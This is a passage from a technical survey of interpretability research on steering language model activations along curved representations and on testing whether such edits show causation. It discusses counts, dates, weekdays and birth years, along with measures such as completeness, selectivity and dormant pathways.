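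The model receives only the edited activation, so a straight step works as long as it ends at the right point on the curve. For example, adding (1, 1) to the activation for 0 lands exactly on 50. The mistake is to use the same direction for every target, or to go halfway from 0 to 100 expecting to reach 50.

To edit along a curve, researchers usually average the activations for each known value and fit a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) through the averages. They then move the activation to the point on the spline that corresponds to the target value.

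### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve. Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line will break, a model has to track this count, although it receives only tokens. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

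After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, almost exactly what the half circle would give. The researchers also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

One reason Gurnee and colleagues give for a model representing a count along a curve is that it has to compare the count with the width of the line of text. Attention heads compare two positions by taking a dot product. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the dot product would be their product. For a width of 50, it would be 2,250 at a count of 45, 2,500 at 50 and 2,750 at 55, with no peak to mark the end of the line of text. On a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between the two points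 and peaks when they line up. A head can also rotate one set of points so that the peak comes a few characters before the end. The researchers found several heads that do this, each with a different offset, and together they give a fine estimate of the characters remaining.

The other reason is that keeping 150 counts distinguishable along one line would require very large activations for the highest counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same length.

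To check that Haiku uses these dimensions, the researchers deleted the leading components from one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random dimensions.

They also edited the count itself, in a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The last line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten more. Haiku correctly predicted a line break, with a probability of 0.79. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the current count and added the average for another count, in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens. They set the earlier token's count six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent. Editing only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a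 line break. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining, which needs only two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

These edits are good evidence that the subspace matters for line breaks, although the finer edits come from a single text. They don't show that editing along one direction would have failed. The researchers replaced one count's average with another's, which by design puts the activation close to the curve, and did not compare this with moving the activation along the linear probe's direction.

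Open models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped text at 150 characters and repeated the averaging in seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families. The first three components explained 94–98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, where they explained 79%. The GPT-2 models also predicted few line breaks correctly. Linear probes worked best in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku. T-Tech made no edits. Its averages also can't separate the number of characters used from the number remaining, because every line had the same width and the two always added up to 150.

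### Editing an estimated average

A halfway edit went wrong in an experiment by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities include one for each possible next number. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution the list was drawn from.

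The researchers kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The activations formed a smooth curve that bent substantially. Varying the standard deviation at a fixed mean of 500 produced another curve, roughly at right angles to the first.

They then tried to move activations for a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 in two ways. The straight edit added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The curved edit followed a spline through the average activations for all the means in between. Both could bring the predicted mean to 500, but the straight edit also raised the predicted spread far above 100, while the curved edit kept it close to 100.

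The straight edit did not have to widen the prediction. In the last layer, where the researchers steered, the model gives every token a score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. A point halfway between two activations has roughly the average of their scores. If the predictions for 300 and 700 were normal distributions with a spread of 100, averaging their scores would give a normal distribution around 500 with the same spread. The model's predictions probably deviate from a normal distribution far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny and hard to get right.

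Wide predictions also occur without any edit. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread grew and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. The straight edit may therefore have produced a state like the one the model is normally in when evidence conflicts, which would still be wrong for someone who wanted a confident estimate of 500.

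Moving along the difference between two probes' weights, rather than the difference between two averages, also widened the prediction. Sarfati and colleagues improved on this by gradually changing the probe direction as the mean rose, but only between about 300 and 500. A curved path can therefore also fail if the researcher estimates it from the wrong vectors.

### Steering release years

The examples so far used tidy, artificial inputs. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used the titles of 29,503 real songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. He looked for a curve representing release year in Llama-2-7B's activations at the end of each title. Those activations also carry information about the artist, the genre and much else.

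Modell's method looks for any smooth function of the year that a linear probe can predict well, instead of fitting a probe only to the year. It finds the most predictable function f₁, then the most predictable function f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. On the half circle, f₁ would be the horizontal position and f₂ the height. In Llama-2-7B, f₁ was very close to the year itself, and later functions picked out narrower periods. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, the leading five separated the decades.

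For each function, the method then computes a vector u, the covariance between the activations and that function. With three functions, the curve is

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + f₃(z)u₃

where z is the year. Since f₁ is nearly the year itself, u₁ points in nearly the same direction as the covariance edit for years. The other two terms bend the line into a curve.

To steer the model towards year z, Modell added αφ(z) at the last token of the title, with α = 100. He did this for 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, at each of the model's 32 layers and for 70 target years. He then asked the model for the release date and summed the probabilities it assigned to years within two of the target.

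The edits had some success, and worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade in which the work really appeared. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The success rate and the best layer also depended heavily on the target year. Edits towards the 1950s were the weakest, because they made the model less likely to answer with a year at all. This may be because the data start in 1950 and so constrain that end of the curve from one side only. For the other decades, the model still gave a valid year about as often as before. Modell plots the success rates but doesn't give the numbers, so they are hard to compare with those of other methods.

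φ(z) estimates the difference between the average activation for works from year z and the overall average. An edit with α = 1 would add a shift of natural size, but this experiment uses α = 100, which puts the edited activation far from the curve, in the direction of the curve's point for year z. The results suggest that this direction determines which year the model gives, but they don't show that the model's answers would change to match if an activation moved along the curve itself.

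There is also no comparison with straight edits. Heinzerling and Inui moved birth years in roughly the right order along single PLS components, so a straight edit might have produced part of this result. A fair comparison would apply both edits at the same size and score them on targets in the middle of the range, where one straight direction should do worst if the curve matters.

### Orderly transitions around the week

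Weekdays have an order that repeats, though they are not really graded, since there are only seven of them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them arranged in a circle. They reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They also reported that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would stand for a time between them.

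In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether edits should follow the circle. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions of the same kind, averaged its activations at layer 28 of 32 for each correct answer, and fitted a closed spline through the seven averages. They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line.

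Moving along the spline changed the model's answers in order: Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. On the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. If the days lay on a perfect ring, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within about a fifth of a radius of the centre, far from Tuesday and Wednesday.

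To measure how natural the answers were, the researchers also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities without any edit. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when they are identical. For each path, they added up the distance between the edited outputs and the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs. They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

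In a further test, they chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. If the activation curve is the right route, the search should find a path close to it. The last two columns of the table give the R² between the fitted activation curve and the path found by the search, and between the same curve and a straight line.

| Variable | Distance from natural outputs, curved edit | Distance from natural outputs, straight edit | Match with the curve, searched path | Match with the curve, straight path |
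|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved edits stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs on average. This is strong evidence against long straight edits at this layer. The backward search also supports the curve, but least clearly for ages, which are most like the graded variables in the earlier sections.

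This is weaker evidence that the points on the curve between the days mean anything. The spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is expected to output those days along the way. Straight lines from each day to the next would pass through the same averages. The claim that the model represents a continuous week depends on what happens between neighbouring days.

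### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested those stretches directly. They fitted the same kind of spline in Llama-3.1-8B, but at layer 2, and edited the activation at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Editing this early leaves most of the network to respond to the change. When they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday, then changed rapidly on the way to the next. The same movement at layer 28 produced a much smoother response.

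They then mapped the plane of the ring, from its centre out to 1.6 times its radius, by measuring how much a tiny change in the layer-2 activation at each point would alter the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays. The areas of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, with more sensitive areas between them. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where a model is insensitive to small changes, so Gupta and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of seven separate states. The map includes the centre of the ring, but it shows only how sensitive the model is there, not which day it would name.

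The strength of the pattern depends on the direction of the tiny change. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, and Mistral 7B 6.7 times. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern was weak along the ring (1.34) and absent across all directions (1.01). There is therefore good evidence for the steps around the ring in two of the models, but the spokes on the map are fairly faint.

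Each weekday name is a separate token, which could by itself create steps in the output. When the researchers removed all the weekday tokens from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity has not yet been shown to indicate a natural activation.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether anything fills the gaps between the days. Time of day was a likely candidate, since Engels and colleagues had found that "early" and "late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours. Clock times caused the same shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously, the hours of one day should spread over most of that gap. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size as clock times did.

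For the most direct evidence, the researchers took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large edit off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. A random edit of the same size barely changed it. The model therefore has a usable direction for the time of day, and it lies almost entirely outside the weekday ring.

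Uncertainty between two days does not produce activations in the gaps between spokes either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to one day's spoke. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21–27% closer to the centre instead of towards the other day. This result comes mainly from pairs two or three days apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly. If distance from the centre also reflects confidence at the point where the model answers a question, a straight edit through the middle of the ring would make the model less confident in any day. That would be consistent with the unrelated words that Wurgaft and colleagues saw there.

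Finally, the researchers took almost 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, and many seemed to lie between days. But when they swapped the other six days into the same excerpt, they found that the surrounding text shifted all seven activations together. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters. When an activation had seemed to lie between days, the surrounding text was usually the cause.

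### What the weekday results settle

The two sets of results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues also tested the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. The output changed in steps when they edited the weekday in the question at layer 2, and smoothly when they edited the answer position at layer 28. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation there changes the output gradually, almost directly. A smooth response at that layer therefore gives little evidence about how the model represents weekdays in earlier layers.

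*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate the two positions. It found that Llama-3.1-8B works out dates by adding numbers rather than by moving around a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The main evidence comes from swapping activations between prompts at layer 18. When activations from "6+8=" were inserted into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When activations from the month question were inserted into "6+8=", it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month.

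The circle for the answer appears at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, after this addition. The late edits by Wurgaft and colleagues therefore moved an answer that the model had already computed. The circle at the weekday in the question appears much earlier, and the model may still use it to identify the day. But the results of Feucht and colleagues count against the idea that models use the circle for the arithmetic itself, at least in this Llama model. The claim by Engels and colleagues is naturally read as saying that models do use it this way.

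Both sides accept that the averages for the seven days form a ring in calendar order, and nothing in the later work supports long straight edits near the output. There is also good evidence that the ring does not encode the time of day, because the edits were compared with control edits of equal size. The broader claim that the model has seven separate states is likely but less well supported, because it depends on the sensitivity measure.

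These results don't show that other curves are made of separate states. There are only seven weekdays, so representing anything between two of them would be of little use to a model, whereas years and estimated averages have many meaningful intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues say that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and leave truly continuous variables for later work. To test a count, one could fit the curve without any examples from 40 to 50, edit the activation to the curve's point for 45, and see whether the model breaks lines as it does at a real count of 45. If it does, points on the curve are meaningful even between the values used to fit it.

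### When a straight edit is enough

A curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The table shows the distance between the half circle and the midpoint of a straight edit from one count on it to another.

| Distance between the counts | Length of the edit | Distance from midpoint to curve | As a share of the edit's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 21% |
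| 20 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 4% |

Halving the distance between two nearby counts cuts the error to about a quarter, but the edit's direction has to suit its starting point. At the left end of the half circle, the curve runs straight up while the probe's direction is horizontal, so even a small step along it leaves the curve. Sarfati and colleagues saw something similar with real activations, where a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became worse at separating neighbouring means the further up the scale they applied it. For a short edit, it is safer to use the difference between the average activations for two nearby values.

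A curved edit also has less advantage over a straight one when the curve is gentle. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared straight edits with a nonlinear method on artificial data with preset curvature. The nonlinear method's advantage grew with curvature, and at high curvature its edits strayed only a third as far from the data's surface as straight edits did. In Haiku, the curves for the characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word bend only moderately near the end of the model. A flat boundary there between words that fit and words that don't predicts line breaks well (an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

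A straight edit is also adequate if there are examples of the target value, because the difference between the average activations for the two values leads from one to the other, however much the curve bends between them. It may be enough, too, if the experimenter only wants a later date or a higher count, not a specific one.

A simple check for a damaging bend is to compare the average activation for a middle value with the midpoint of the averages for a low and a high value. For the means in Llama-3.2-1B, this would compare the average for 500 with the midpoint of the averages for 300 and 700. If the gap is small relative to the distance between the low and high averages, a straight edit should be safe across that range. If the gap is large, the straight edit may still work, because later layers could ignore the difference. This can be tested by inserting the midpoint and the middle average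 into the model in separate runs and comparing the output probabilities. The comparison should cover the full distribution, because the straight edit in Llama-3.2-1B got the mean right but the spread wrong.

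## What the cases show about testing for causation

The researchers in the six cases edited different kinds of variables and checked the results in different ways.

| Variable | Labels | Method for finding the direction | Edit | Checks and controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb bias | The model's average preference for each verb | Beta regression on principal components | Setting each verb's bias to a chosen value | Reversed and equal targets; held-out verbs, for prediction only | Differences between verbs reversed or disappeared, as predicted |
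| Birth years and other numbers | The model's own answers | Partial least squares | Adding a component at 80 strengths | Names left out of the fitting; questions about other properties | Answers moved mostly in order, but other properties moved too |
| Birth years again | True years | Least squares, ridge regression and DAS | Interchanging one coordinate | Comparison of the three directions | No effect with least squares, partial control with the other two |
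| Political slant | Lawmakers' votes | Ridge regression for each attention head | Adding a fixed vector to up to 96 heads | Shuffled labels, for prediction only; human ratings of some essays | Slant of essays followed the strength, with some contradictions |
| Problem difficulty | Students' results in one study, language models' results in the other | Linear probes | Adding a fixed vector | None reported in one study; random and perpendicular directions in the other | Higher accuracy in one study, no clear effect in the other |
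| Counts, dates and weekdays | Known values in the prompt or answer | Average activations for each value, usually joined by a curve | Moving from one value's average to another's | Straight edits; random dimensions | Curved edits gave more natural outputs than long straight ones |

The outcomes are hard to compare because each case used a different criterion for success. For political slant, the essays' ratings had to correlate with the strength of the edit. For verb bias, a sloping line had to become flat, which is much harder to produce by accident.

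### From any effect to the requested value

An edit that changes the output shows only that the direction has some effect. Emneby and colleagues measure this effect for single principal components as causal operativity, the average absolute change in the output after an interchange. The measure ignores the sign, so a jump of three decades counts the same whether it moves the answer closer to the source's decade or further away. It is therefore useful mainly for showing that a direction has no effect. The least-squares direction for birth years failed even this test, and steering along Gjølbye and colleagues' difficulty direction had no effect larger than the noise.

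A direction that affects the output has an even chance of moving it the right way, so the correct sign is weak evidence by itself. Testing more items may not add much. A direction that happens to favour the PD construction will probably do so for all 22 verbs, so 22 shifts the same way are little better evidence than one. The Flip edit was a better test because the verbs had to move in different directions. Steering for political slant mostly moved essays the right way, but Zhang found that it moved some judgements and votes the opposite way. For difficulty, the right sign is unclear, since steering towards "easier" raised accuracy in one model and lowered it in another.

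If the effect grows steadily with the size of the edit, the edit probably isn't just breaking the model at some threshold. Heinzerling and Inui tried 80 strengths and Kim and colleagues tried seven, and both found fairly steady growth for their main variables. Zhou and colleagues include a strength setting in their formula but report results only at full strength. Steady growth doesn't show which variable the edit changes, because a direction that makes every number larger would also move birth years steadily later.

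The most demanding test of the output is whether it changes by the requested amount. A plot of obtained values against requested ones shows this, with every point on the diagonal if the edit is perfect. The table gives the results of five hypothetical edits for a person whose birth year the unedited model gives as 1900.

| Edit | Request 1800 | Request 1850 | Request 1950 | Request 2000 | Slope | Rank correlation |
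|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1800 | 1850 | 1950 | 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| Half strength | 1850 | 1875 | 1925 | 1950 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Upwards only | 1900 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Earlier or later, nothing finer | 1850 | 1850 | 1950 | 1950 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Same answer every time | 1920 | 1920 | 1920 | 1920 | 0 | undefined |

The half-strength edit keeps the order perfectly but misses every target, so a high Spearman correlation is weak evidence of control. It has the same slope as the edit that works only upwards. Doubling the strength would fix the half-strength edit but make the upwards-only edit overshoot, so the individual points matter as well as the slope. The edit that distinguishes only earlier from later treats the year as a category, yet it has a higher slope than the half-strength edit.

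Emneby and colleagues' plot of intended against actual changes covers 400 pairs of people, so an edit that gave everyone the average decade would also produce an upward slope. If the base and source years are unrelated and equally spread, the covariance between intended and actual change under this edit equals the variance of the base years, and the intended change has twice that variance. The slope would be 0.5, the same as for an edit that moved every answer halfway to its target. With one person and many targets, the slope would be 0 for the averaging edit and 0.5 for the halfway edit.

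Few of the edits passed this test. The ridge edits in the toy model came close. The verb-bias edits passed an indirect version of it, because equalising the verbs flattens the line only if the edit is as strong as the natural effect. The belief edits by Balcells and colleagues came closest in full-sized language models.

### Comparing the edit with other edits

Any edit can disturb a model, so researchers compare their direction with random ones. Gjølbye and colleagues used only one random direction. Beating one is weak evidence, because a direction with no special role would do so half the time. It would beat every one of 19 random directions only one time in 20.

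The comparison is fair only if the edits are the same size. In Emneby and colleagues' data, the inert least-squares direction is a poor control for the ridge direction, because two people typically differ by only 0.2 along the least-squares direction and by 2.8 along the ridge direction. Random directions would be fairer, because interchanges along them would move the activation about as far as those along the ridge direction. The largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions captures 1/4,096 of that on average, or 6.2, compared with a variance of 3.8 along the ridge direction.

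A steering vector can beat a random direction of the same length without being specific to its task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B to change present-tense verbs to the past tense. On their scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 means the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at every later layer. Their steering vector scored 0.54 and a random direction of the same length scored 0.18. But a vector for a different task scored 0.67, so the success had little to do with the past tense. By contrast, in Llama-3.1-8B, a vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, and none of the other directions scored above 0.09.

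A direction fitted to shuffled labels is also a stricter control than a random direction. By chance, shuffled labels covary most with the components that vary most, so their covariance direction follows the natural variation in the data, and a model is more likely to respond to edits along it. Heinzerling and Inui used shuffled labels to check their probes' predictions, as did Kim and colleagues. Editing along the shuffled-label directions would also test the rest of the procedure, including any search over layers and strengths. For verb bias, the shuffling would have to swap biases between verbs, so that each verb's 100 vectors still shared one label. If the vectors were shuffled individually, the regression could not memorise the verbs, as it can with the real labels, and the control would be too easy to beat.

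Testing edits on items that were not used to fit the direction guards against directions that work only on the fitted examples. Heinzerling and Inui did this with 100 people or places, but Zhou and colleagues and Emneby and colleagues used held-out data only to test prediction. For a graded variable, it is more informative to leave out a whole range of values than random items, as in the test suggested for counts between 40 and 50.

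An edit can pass all these tests and still change many other things. Heinzerling and Inui's edits also changed properties they were not meant to change, and steering towards "easier" produced code. A plot of obtained values against requested values would show neither problem.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose a way to weigh the intended effect against side effects. They define completeness as how fully an edit changes the target property and selectivity as how little it changes others. Both measures use validation probes, which the researchers train on different data from the probes that guide the edits. Let P be the probabilities that a validation probe assigns to the target property's categories after the edit, and P* the intended ones, with all the probability on the new category. Then

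completeness = 1 − TV(P, P*)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property that should stay the same, let Q and Q′ be the probabilities before and after the edit. Then

selectivity = 1 − TV(Q′, Q) / m

where m is the largest possible distance from Q. The harmonic mean of the two measures is the edit's reliability:

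reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit should make a subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probabilities for the number of another noun move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or 0.71. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is 0.80. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its reliability is near 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

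Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in BERT, and no method was reliable in every layer. Methods that set a new value were more reliable than methods that erased the property, and more reliable edits had larger effects on the model's behaviour.

However, a high score doesn't show how an edit works. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) designed their edits without a probe, adjusting the final-layer activation to make the desired word, such as "are", more probable than the original one, such as "is". On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this scored 0.87 for reliability, compared with 0.77 for an older probe-based method. The edit targets only the output word, but the validation probe classifies the result as a plural subject, presumably because activations that lead to "are" normally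 follow plural subjects.

Both definitions have to change for graded targets. Total variation treats all wrong values as equally wrong. If the target is 1850 and the probe puts all its probability on 1849, completeness is 0, the same as for 1321. One alternative that takes distance into account is

completeness = 1 − |requested − obtained| / |requested − original|

If the model's answer was 1902, the target is 1950 and the edited answer is 1932, the score is 1 − 18/48 = 0.625. The score is 0 if the answer doesn't change and negative if it moves further from the target. The ratio is unstable when the requested change is small, so for a set of edits it is safer to divide the sum of the squared errors by the same sum without any edits. By that measure, the ridge interchanges for birth years score 0.48 and the least-squares ones 0. Where the output is a distribution over ordered values, researchers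 can replace total variation with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.

Selectivity is harder to adapt, because graded variables usually correlate with others. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on data in which the two properties were independent, so that a probe for one wouldn't detect the other instead. Researchers still have to decide beforehand which properties should change with the target. An edit to the year of birth, for example, arguably should move the year of death as well. They can then measure changes in the remaining properties in units of each property's natural standard deviation. A 200-year edit will usually disturb these more than a 10-year edit, so researchers should compare the side effects of two methods only when both change the target by the same amount.

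### Dormant pathways

Even if the obtained values match the requested values perfectly, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) showed that an interchange can have exactly the expected effect by activating a dormant parallel pathway, a route to the output that the model does not normally use.

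A network with three hidden numbers shows how this can happen. For an input x, it computes a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and it outputs c + 2b. Without edits, the output equals x and comes entirely from c, because b is 0 for every input. Editing b would still change the output, but editing a would not, even though a also equals x.

In the plane of a and b, a base with x = 1 lies at (1, 0) and a source with x = 5 lies at (5, 0). An interchange along the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds 2 to both coordinates of the base, which moves it to (3, 2). The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the source's value, although c still holds 1. The difference in a determines how far the activation moves, and the change in b produces the new output. The same happens for every base and source, so all the points in the plot would lie on the diagonal.

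Swapping a and b together exposes the problem, because it moves the base to (5, 0) but leaves the output at 1, even though the narrower interchange seems to work perfectly. A ridge regression fitted to x would have avoided this problem, because it gives b no weight and weights a and c equally. An interchange along its direction sets both a and c to 5, and the output changes through c, as it normally would. DAS could find either direction, since both produce the right outputs.

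A later version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates the effect in two language tasks, one about recalling facts and one about identifying who receives something in a sentence. In the second task, swapping one direction within a feed-forward layer changed the model's predictions considerably, but swapping the entire layer did not. The researchers argue that such pathways should be common. Liu and Chen's results suggest that these pathways are rare in unmodified models, although their check could miss some.

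Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test can reject good explanations. They also attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

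One reason to be cautious about the label is that a feed-forward block typically has several times as many internal numbers as outputs. Nearly every direction inside it therefore has a part that cannot affect the output, so finding such a part does not by itself indicate a problem. But the toy network's arithmetic still holds, and its diagonal direction does control the output. An edit along that direction is misleading only if someone concludes from it that the network normally computes its answer that way.

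### Departures from natural activations

Edits that produce unnatural activations can activate dormant pathways, which is one of their dangers. Grant and colleagues examined three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large set of learned features. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

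Such a departure from natural activations can have no effect on later layers. Part of the change may disappear when the next layer multiplies the activation by its weights. Later layers may also respond only to the sign of a coordinate, so moving it from 1 to 0.3 would leave the output the same, even though the move could create a combination with other coordinates that never occurs naturally. For a graded variable, the same move should change the output, because the exact value of the coordinate is supposed to matter.

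Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful departure in a small circuit that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units' outputs is positive. Natural A inputs activate one of the first two units, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the difference between the average A and B activations makes the circuit assign both kinds of class B input to A, but for one kind this happens only because the edit activates the third unit. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, where a natural input would not produce C. Someone who tested the edit in only one context could easily miss this.

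As a remedy, they propose adding a penalty to DAS training. For each interchange, they average natural activations that already have the values the edited activation should have, then penalise the edited activation's distance from that average. In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the interchanges less accurate. In a synthetic task, they trained with a version of the penalty alone, and the resulting directions worked better than ordinary DAS directions on classes outside the training data.

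Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the risk without eliminating it, since even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The method also needs natural examples of the target value. To set a birth year to 1940, for example, a researcher could average the model's activations for people born around 1940. The penalty would then pull the edit towards roughly the point that the curved edits are designed to reach directly.

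### Pushing the output or changing the state

An edit can raise the probability of a particular answer, or it can change a value from which later steps compute their answers. Shih and colleagues designed a task to tell these effects apart. A model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The rules come from two eight-element mathematical groups, Q₈ and D₈, so each state and move together determine exactly one correct next state.

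The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on such sequences. They then edited the layer 12 activation at the token that shows the current hidden bit, leaving the written token unchanged. The edit added the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, within a 16-dimensional subspace. They call this a register edit, after the registers where a processor keeps the values it is working on.

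Suppose that the written state is s, the edit changes it internally to s̃, and the next move is m. A model that computes from the edited state should answer with the hidden bit of m(s̃), whereas a model that ignores the edit should answer with that of m(s). Shih and colleagues tested cases where the two differ and used two measures:

register agreement = P(answer matches m(s̃))

counterfactual update selectivity = P(answer matches m(s̃)) − P(answer matches m(s))

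Register agreement was 0.80 for Q₈ and 0.91 for D₈, compared with about 0.02 for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension. Counterfactual update selectivity, the share of answers that match the edited state minus the share that match the original, was about 0.60 for Q₈ and 0.83 for D₈. Despite its name, it does not measure side effects. It also adds little to register agreement here because the answer is nearly always one of two bits. If 80% of answers match the edited state, about 20% match the original, which gives a selectivity of 0.60.

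These scores could still come from an edit that favours one particular answer. To rule that out, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The answers changed too, and they matched the move in the prompt more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈. The researchers also inserted activations from real sequences that had continued with a different move. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, and in the rest it gave the continuation from the source sequence.

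The same edit failed in the original model and in a version trained only on final answers. A probe could read the current bit perfectly in both models, since the bit is written in the prompt, but their next answers stayed at chance. Training on the intermediate states had made the model use the bit.

Ordinary steering can look just as successful when judged only by the model's output. For Q₈, a steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the subspace of the register edit. In the tense and translation tasks, full-size steering scored 0.54 and 0.82, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations for a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. Scaled down to that typical length, they scored only 0.007 and 0.017.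 Copying in the natural activation at the same layer also had almost no effect.

Successful steering therefore did not recreate the activation the model normally has at that point. This result covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The information the model normally uses could lie at other positions or build up over several layers.

A comparable test for birth years would use questions whose answers depend on the year in different ways. If an edit moves Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, the model's answer for his age in 1950 should fall from 48 to 21. An edit that only pushes the model towards larger numbers would raise that answer.

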